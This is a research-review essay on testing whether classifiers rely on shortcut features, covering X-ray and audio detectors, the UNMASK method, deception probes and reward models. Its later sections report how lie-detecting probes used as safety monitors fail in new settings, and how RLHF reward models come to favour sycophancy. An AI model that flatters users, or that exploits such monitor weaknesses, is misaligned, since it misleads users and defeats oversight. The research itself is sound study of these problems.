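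Signed averages don't remove every side effect of editing. In the age task with balanced data, removing a smile lowered the predicted probability by 0.09 and adding one lowered it by 0.04. If the classifier used smiles, the two edits should have moved its prediction in opposite directions, so at least part of the response was to the editing itself. With the perfectly correlated drains, adding a drain raised the probability by 0.22 but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, perhaps because the edit left traces of the drain. Weng and colleagues also warn that the generator may have learned the same correlation as the classifier, and so may alter signs of disease along with the shortcut. To limit this, they trained the guiding classifier for the medical images only on patients with the disease.

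In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested the X-ray view, a feature that affects the whole image. Patients with a lot of fluid around the lungs often can't stand, so radiographers X-ray them lying down and from the front, rather than standing and from behind. A classifier can therefore use the view as a shortcut for detecting fluid. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers on data with increasingly strong links between view and fluid, then generated each test image as it would have looked from the other view. The flip rate rose from 11 to 47 per cent, while all ten classifiers' AUCs on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

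### Edited sound recordings

Sound is easier to edit precisely. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors of synthetic speech. In a standard training collection, real and synthetic recordings happen to contain different amounts of silence, especially at the start, because of how people prepared the files.

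One framework divides the properties of a recording into three kinds: traces that speech synthesis itself leaves in the sound, by-products of a particular production process such as silence, and effects of the channel such as telephone compression. Only the traces are core features. A test for reliance on a by-product should change the by-product without altering or hiding the traces. Silence is well suited to this because it contains no speech.

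They added four seconds of silence to the start of every test recording and measured a detection cost that combines misses and false alarms. They report how much the cost rose relative to its original value. The table converts their figures back into costs, where lower is better.

| Training | Original recordings | Silence added | Frequencies below 2 kHz removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence kept, one collection | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
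| Silence kept, two collections | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Silence often trimmed, one collection | 0.203 | 0.18 | 1.83 |
| Silence often trimmed, two collections | 0.261 | 0.52 | 1.25 |

The first detector's cost rose by a factor of more than 60, while the third detector's fell slightly. Rubio and colleagues conclude that the first detector relies on silence and that training with trimmed recordings removes this reliance. The conclusion about silence is plausible, although the factor is large partly because the original cost was close to zero. The conclusion about training doesn't fit the last row, where the detector was also trained on trimmed recordings but its cost rose by 0.26, as much as the first detector's.

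The added silence was much longer than any in the training data, so some detectors may have reacted to an unusual recording rather than using silence as a cue. Besides trimming, other changes to the training recordings added noise and echoes or blanked out short stretches, which could make a detector more tolerant of unusual inputs in general. A cleaner test would move silences of ordinary length between real and synthetic recordings.

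Removing the low frequencies worsened every detector's performance. Rubio and colleagues attribute this to the loss of genuine traces of synthesis, so the edit cannot show whether the detectors relied on shortcuts.

### UNMASK: from proposed cues to edited text

All these experiments began with a suspected feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) also automates the search for suspect features, for text classifiers. The main test used BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, both trained on the natural language inference dataset MNLI.

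A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that might predict those labels, such as a negation in the hypothesis. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false. For MNLI, it produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after faulty and duplicate ones were removed.

UNMASK runs each program on 5,000 examples and checks whether the pattern is more common with one label than with the others. The association must hold in two separate parts of the data after correcting for the number of tests. UNMASK keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns.

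*Screening on conflict examples.* Let b be a pattern and k its associated label. UNMASK takes the examples that have the pattern but a different true label, and calculates how often the model wrongly predicts k:

r = P(prediction = k | b present, true label ≠ k).

If r is not significantly higher than the rate at which the model predicts k without the pattern, UNMASK drops the pattern.

To verify that a model uses a pattern as a shortcut, UNMASK has a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while preserving the label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut if the probability of k falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

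All ten MNLI patterns passed the screen. The last step confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the results were the same across three training runs of each model. The table gives the average fall for BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Pairs | Fall in probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 106 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neither | 93 | 11.1 points | Both |
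| Negation in hypothesis | Contradicts | 421 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 75 | 6.7 points | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 27 | 7.4 points | Neither |

Of the ten patterns, the last had the strongest association with its label. Ravuru and Srivastava take its rejection as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong association in the data. The point is right, but this pattern is a poor example. For BERT, the fall was about as large as for negation, which passed with 421 pairs. This pattern had 27 pairs, so the test had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

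A retraining experiment provides independent evidence that the confirmed patterns matter. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to retrain BERT, its accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, rose from 52 to 65 per cent in the best case.

The screening step is weakest on the shortcuts that are hardest to detect from errors. If no example contradicts the pattern, r is undefined and the pattern can't pass. If only a few do, r is too uncertain to be significant. UNMASK calculates r on the training data, so a model that has memorised its training labels could also appear to ignore the pattern. An earlier filter also excludes any pattern found in more than 90 per cent of a label's examples, on the assumption that it is part of the label's definition. This would discard the name Reuters in the fake-news corpus, for example.

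Counterfactual pairs don't need conflict examples, so an analyst could skip the screen and test every associated pattern directly. The screen is mainly meant to save the cost of generating edits, which was about seven dollars for MNLI.

### Edits that change more than the shortcut

A person checked 100 of the accepted rewrites and found that 94 preserved the label, including 45 of the 50 for natural language inference. The other five inference rewrites were borderline, such as one that softened "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten really changed the label, a model that ignored the shortcut could still lower its probability for the original label by up to 10 points on average, more than several of the drops that UNMASK counted as reliance on the shortcut.

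RoBERTa received the same rewrites. On three patterns where BERT's probability fell by 7 to 10 points, RoBERTa's changed by less than 3, so the rewrites alone are unlikely to explain BERT's response.

UNMASK also removes patterns together when several occur in the same text, so the measured fall is an upper limit on what each one contributes. If two cues carry much the same information, as the agency's name and the writing style did in the fake-news corpus, removing only one can understate its contribution because the other is still there. A prediction that doesn't flip is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the removed feature.

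In sentiment classification, UNMASK tested 13 patterns, such as the presence of "excellent" or "superb", and confirmed none as shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success because such words are what the task is about. But the label check requires the review to stay positive, so a rewrite that removes "excellent" has to express the praise in other words. A classifier that depends heavily on words of praise would therefore pass this test.

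Automatic editing also involves a trade-off between changing the output and preserving the text. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise a text repeatedly until a classifier's output changes. More rounds flip the classifier's output more often, but after about four the text drifts from the original faster. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) distinguishes flips that land near real examples of the new class from those that don't. Flips with no such examples nearby may only show how the model behaves on inputs it will never receive.

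### Placebo edits

A *placebo edit* alters an input in the same way and to a similar extent as the real edit but leaves the suspected feature alone. Examples include erasing a drain-sized patch of an X-ray away from the drain, passing the image through the generator without requesting a change, and paraphrasing a sentence while keeping its negation. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes the logic of such controls in medicine and social science. Researchers repeat the analysis where the effect should be absent, and if they find it anyway, they have reason to doubt the main result.

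The quantity of interest is then the difference

flip rate under the real edit − flip rate under the placebo edit.

If erasing drains flips 20 per cent of predictions and erasing similar patches elsewhere flips 18 per cent, the classifier is mostly reacting to the erasure itself. Alavi's PEEL makes this kind of comparison.

In the experiment on X-ray views, 11 per cent of predictions flipped even without bias in the training data, which suggests that the generated images also differed in other ways. Regenerating each image with its original view would show how many predictions flip because of the generator alone. In a separate check, Xing and colleagues ran another classifier on images whose view had been changed, and its predictions matched the original fluid label in only 73 per cent of them. Some of the mismatches were probably that classifier's mistakes, since its AUC was between 0.81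 and 0.86.

A placebo edit, which erases a patch elsewhere in the image, doesn't detect every fault in the generator. The placebo would miss a generator that removes signs of disease whenever it removes a drain. To find that fault, the analyst would need a radiologist to compare the original and edited images.

### Who decides that a feature is spurious?

Some methods don't require the analyst to name a feature first. A *counterfactual explainer* looks for a small, realistic change that reverses the model's decision and shows it to the analyst. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives two examples from a classifier of smiling faces. In one, the explainer changed the mouth into a smile. In the other, it left the mouth alone and made a watermark more opaque. The second change strongly suggests a shortcut, but only to someone who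 knows that watermarks have nothing to do with smiling.

Methods that use explainers to repair models need the same judgement from a "teacher". In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), the teacher is sometimes a person who accepts or discards each pair, but usually a second classifier trained on data without the shortcut. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar classifier on two datasets, and the paper's first author is the teacher for ordinary photographs. A developer with a new dataset has no classifier known to be free of the shortcut, so a person has to judge the pairs.

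UNMASK's results for toxic comments show why this judgement matters. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it by 67, the largest effect of the ten patterns. The method counts both as shortcuts. Most moderators would agree about the religious words, but many would say a toxicity classifier should respond to insults.

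The analyst makes a judgement even earlier, by assuming that an edit leaves the true label unchanged. Recolouring a digit changes the predictions of a classifier that follows colour, whether shape or colour determines the true label. If shape determines it, the label stays the same and changing the prediction is a mistake. If colour determines it, the recoloured image will usually have a different label, and the classifier is right to change its answer.

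## Language-model classifiers, probes and reward models

Developers of language models use other, often smaller, models to monitor and train them. A classifier may flag lies or harmful advice in a conversation. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, applied to the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. A *reward model* scores responses, and developers train a language model, called the *policy*, to write responses that score highly. This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward model learns from people's choices between responses.

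"In-distribution" means something different for each component.

| Component | Input | Label | In-distribution test data | Data in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | A passage or conversation | Whether it has some property, such as containing a lie | Held-out passages from the same collection | Real conversations |
| Probe | Activations | Whether the model is, say, lying | Held-out prompts of the same design | Situations nobody designed |
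| Reward model | A prompt and two responses | Which response an annotator preferred | Held-out pairs from the same collection | Responses from a policy trained to raise the score |

### Which premises hold

The argument from residuals depends on training finding the best in-distribution predictor. A fine-tuned classifier, which is a whole language model trained further on labelled texts, may come close. A linear probe usually can't, but a narrower version of the argument still applies. As with least squares, a logistic-regression probe trained without a penalty on its weights has training residuals that are uncorrelated with any linear function of the activations. If such a function can tell Spanish from English, a plot of these residuals against language will be flat, whether or not the probe uses language. Activations also often have thousands of dimensions, so a probe may fit a few hundred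 examples perfectly and leave no residuals.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ depends on the difference between their scores:

P̂ = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Let A be 1 if the annotator prefers y and 0 otherwise. If no change to the scores could lower the loss, then for every feature φ of a prompt and response,

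E[(A − P̂)(φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′))] = 0.

The argument carries over almost unchanged to reward models. If φ is length, the residuals do not correlate with the difference in length between the two responses, however much the score depends on it. But using a reward model to train a policy shifts the distribution of responses it scores, because the training searches for responses with unusually high scores.

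### Two text features that always coincide

In August 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an experiment on training data in which two features always coincide. In one example, the first class contains only Spanish passages with code, and the second contains only English prose. Held-out errors can't show whether a classifier uses the language or the code. The researchers therefore tested classifiers on the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English passages with code.

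The researchers defined 37 features with two values each, such as the language of a passage and whether it makes a false claim. They could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs, and trained on each pair with both ways of matching their values, which made 1,326 contests. One language model wrote the passages and another checked their features. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to name the class, and trained linear probes on the same model's activations.

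For features F and G, they measured how strongly the classifier favoured F over G on the missing combinations, as an average of log-odds. They found that one strength score s per feature predicts this quantity D well:

D(F, G) ≈ s(F) − s(G).

Like chess ratings, the scores can be used to predict which of two features will win. The researchers left out one pair at a time, calculated the scores from the rest, and predicted the winner correctly for 92.4 per cent of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5 per cent with probes.

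A short calculation explains the result for probes. Let d_F be the average change in activations when a passage has feature F, and d_G the same for G. If the two effects add, the training classes differ by d_F + d_G, and a strongly regularised probe scores passages roughly along that direction. Passages with F but not G lie (d_F − d_G)/2 from the midpoint between the classes, so their score is

(d_F + d_G) · (d_F − d_G)/2 = (|d_F|² − |d_G|²)/2.

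The probe thus follows whichever feature changes the activations more, regardless of which one the developer meant it to learn.

Language and leetspeak (writing digits for letters) were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest, although these are the most important for a safety monitor to detect. In a test of lying against emotional tone, one passage claimed in a flat tone that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The classifier gave odds of about 270 to 1 that the passage belonged with the flat, truthful ones.

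Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned classifier rely more on it but barely affected the probe. The instruction changed the model's answer but had little effect on its activations on the passage. Adding training examples of one missing combination, labelled by the intended feature, corrected the other combination in 69 per cent of cases. The failures were mostly in safety-related features such as lying, so a few kinds of conflict example may not be enough to train a good lie detector.

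AI systems ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers describe the project as slightly less rigorous than a typical mid-programme research update. They put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80 per cent, and think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. Another language model generated the passages, so the "lies" were false statements in a text, not lies told by Qwen3-1.7B. A small model may also fail to recognise some falsehoods, and a classifier built on it could not learn to use the ones it misses. In fine-tuning with a 27-billion-parameter model, safety-related features did become stronger, especially those for harmful advice.

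### Deception probes in new settings

Real training sets are less extreme, but probes for deception show a similar performance gap between familiar and new data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows results for the probe that did best in each new setting.

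| Behaviour | AUC on held-out data | New setting | AUC there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | Scenarios with identical answers | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Role-play with different answers | 0.706 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.993 | Real conversations | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | Arithmetic | 0.879 |

The deception probes learned from pairs in which the model received the same unfinished true fact, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The first new setting also varies only the instruction within a pair, while the role-play varies only the answer. A probe that detected only the effect of a deceptive instruction, and not whether an answer was a lie, would therefore do well in the first setting and badly in the role-play.

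The sycophancy data allow a more exact check. Sycophantic replies agree with a user who is wrong, and 29 per cent of the other replies agree with a user who is right. A probe that detected only agreement would have an AUC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The actual probe did much better than that on held-out data. On the arithmetic set it did hardly better, if that set has the same proportions. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not compare scores on sycophantic and genuine agreement. The held-out data contain the conflict examples needed for that comparison.

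They consider model size the most plausible reason their probes did worse than earlier ones. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had scored 0.964 on the same role-play data. But in the study that introduced the high-stakes data, the probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion one. Size accounts for three points there, while the gap between the two studies on real conversations is about 20 points.

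### Is deception one thing?

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues offer another explanation in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), that deception is several different things. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten deception datasets. A standard probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, scored between 0.374 and 0.984 across all ten. They also trained probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best of these for each dataset gave an average score of 0.797, compared with 0.689 for the standard probe.

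Choosing the best probe after seeing the results makes this approach look better than it is. On artificial data where the kind of deception was known in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. Some probes also did well on many kinds of deception, which suggests the kinds have something in common.

Variety doesn't easily explain an AUC of 0.374 either. A probe for one kind of deception should score about 0.5 on an unrelated kind. A score well below that means the probe uses something that tends to rate honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered a question truthfully, and the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie.

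*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) gives more direct evidence that probes fail to use information that would carry over to new settings. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. When Yoo and Skapars restricted the probe to a few of the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most, the scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832. They used labelled examples from the new settings to choose these directions, but still trained the probe's weights only on role-play. The role-play data therefore contained a usable signal, and ordinary training had put weight on other directions.

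When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without any target data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. Its judgement, which came from outside the labelled data, recovered most of the improvement in one setting and a quarter in the other.

### Truth, obedience and role-play

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes from earlier work. To identify what the probes use instead of truth, they put truth in conflict with three features that often accompany it.

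- *Likelihood:* earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model is more likely to give one.
- *Persona belief:* the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false.
- *Compliance:* the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model's two possible answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

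In another test, models played characters such as a flat-earther. In the first version, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed the character's prompt. In the second, both followed the character's prompt. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
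| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A probe could get the high scores in the first column just by recognising the prompt. When both answers have the same prompt, two of the probes do worse than guessing. Results are worse still on the compliance test, where an AUC of 0.032 means that the probe ranked the obedient false answer as more truthful in about 97 per cent of comparisons. Honesty and instruction-following go together in most training data because language models usually learn both.

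The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. In a third of its training data, the model was instructed to answer questions falsely, so truth did not always coincide with obedience or likelihood. The probe's perfect scores on the three tests are therefore unsurprising, and its score with the characters is better evidence. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.171 with the characters, so other misleading features probably remain.

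Whether a flat-earther character lies by calling the Earth flat depends partly on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count the claim as a lie because it contradicts the model's answers as an ordinary assistant. A developer who wanted to know whether the model stayed in character would treat the character's beliefs as the core feature.

### Why length and agreement help a reward model

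Preference data tend to favour longer responses and responses that agree with the user. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equally good responses 60 per cent of the time. A reward model that ignores length is right on half of these pairs. One that adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to the longer response's score is right on 60 per cent, and its predicted probabilities match the annotators' choice rates exactly. It is wrong only on pairs where the annotator chose the shorter response. An analyst would easily find that pattern, but could reasonably attribute it to differences in taste.

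Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a matching result for agreement. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap between responses that endorse a user's false belief and responses that correct it equals the average log-odds with which annotators prefer the endorsement. They also show what happens when developers optimise the policy. In the ideal case,

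π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) e^(βr(x, y)),

where π_base is the policy before this training and β is the strength of optimisation. Suppose the original policy endorses a false belief 30 per cent of the time, and annotators prefer endorsement 60 per cent of the time. If all endorsements have the same reward, and all corrections do too, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5^β. With β = 5, the rate rises to 76 per cent. A mild preference among annotators can become a strong habit in the policy.

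Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour sycophancy, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that gave in to the user and 64 that did not. Public reward models scored the sycophantic responses higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

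### Counterfactual tests of reward models

Changing only the user's stated opinion reveals a reward model's reliance on agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often reward models that had favoured the right answer switched after the user suggested a wrong one. The rates ranged from 11.7 to 86.9 per cent across five models and four sets of questions. Removing the direction in the activations that a probe associated with agreement cut one model's rate from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent on one set, but raised another's from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent on a different set.

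*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests reward models by adding a sycophantic phrase to the start of both the preferred and the rejected response in some pairs. If a model gives a fixed bonus for the phrase, both scores rise by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Adding the phrase to only one response at a time would reveal the bonus.

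*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to weight preference pairs while training a reward model. Fixed rules strip formatting, padding or stock phrases from the preferred response and are meant to preserve its content. If the edit greatly changes the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, or leaves the edited response scoring below the rejected one, DynaCF gives the pair less weight. It recalculates the weights as training proceeds. When the weights were calculated only once, before training, the reward model did worse than with ordinary training.

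They tested the results on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs give the worse response the more attractive presentation.

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

With ordinary training, the smaller model chose the worse response in most hard pairs. DynaCF raised its accuracy on those pairs to the level of guessing, still 41 points below its accuracy on easy pairs. DynaCF counts a pair that the model already ranks wrongly as a reversal, even if the edit changes nothing. It may therefore reduce the weight of examples that contradict the shortcut, which could limit the improvement.

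*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) proposes PRISM, which penalises correlations between the reward and a list of features. On RM-Bench, the reward's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy fell almost to zero. But accuracy was 90.6 per cent on easy pairs and 46.9 per cent on hard ones, so presentation still had a large influence. The model may have relied on other aspects of presentation, or on the listed features in ways that cancel out in an overall correlation.

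### Suppressing one cue

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study what happens to a policy when developers correct a reward model for one such feature. They trained a small Llama model with length penalties of different sizes, using four random seeds for each. With the largest penalty, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

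Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence, since short responses leave less room for expressing doubt. The reward model stayed the same, but the policy earned its score in a different way. The correction clearly did harm, but the evidence that confidence was the reason is weaker, because the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy and shorter answers might be less accurate for other reasons.

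They also prove that evaluating a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't rule out such harm. They construct four cases that share the same evaluation data, reward models and true rewards, and differ only in the policy that training starts from. Training succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, shifts to a different spurious feature in a third and overcorrects in the fourth. Every score on the evaluation data is identical across the four cases, even a score that uses the true rewards. The evaluation data do not show what the trained policy will write, so they cannot distinguish the cases, just as the data could not distinguish the two coloured-digit worlds.

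Developers can collect that evidence by training a policy, or selecting the best of many responses, and then measuring accuracy and several other features of the output, although this covers only the features they thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none was published with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

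### When annotators prefer the cue

Unlike a chest drain, agreement with the user would still predict the label in use. If the same annotators judged the trained policy's responses, many would still prefer the agreeable ones. Agreement is therefore not a shortcut if the reward model's purpose is to predict annotators' choices. Shapira and colleagues accordingly describe sycophancy as a property of the preference distribution, not a failure of reward modelling.

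A feature that annotators prefer becomes a shortcut for a reward model if their choice is a stand-in for something else, such as accuracy. New preference pairs from the same annotators would not expose the problem, even on new topics, because the labels would reflect the same preference. The developer needs labels from another source, such as questions with known answers, which are easier to find for arithmetic than for advice about a quarrel.

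Length is harder to classify because it often accompanies useful detail, so a length penalty can remove explanation along with padding. PRISM even separates helpfulness and creativity from the reward, though many developers would want a reward model to measure them.

A reward model can still learn to reward unwanted behaviour when a model that follows written principles replaces the human annotators. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of a Gemma model whose constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted reward for sycophancy was positive. The paper points out that preference labels "indicate which response is preferred but not why". It therefore also fits a version that can't give undesirable behaviours a positive weight, but this requires someone to decide first which behaviours are undesirable.
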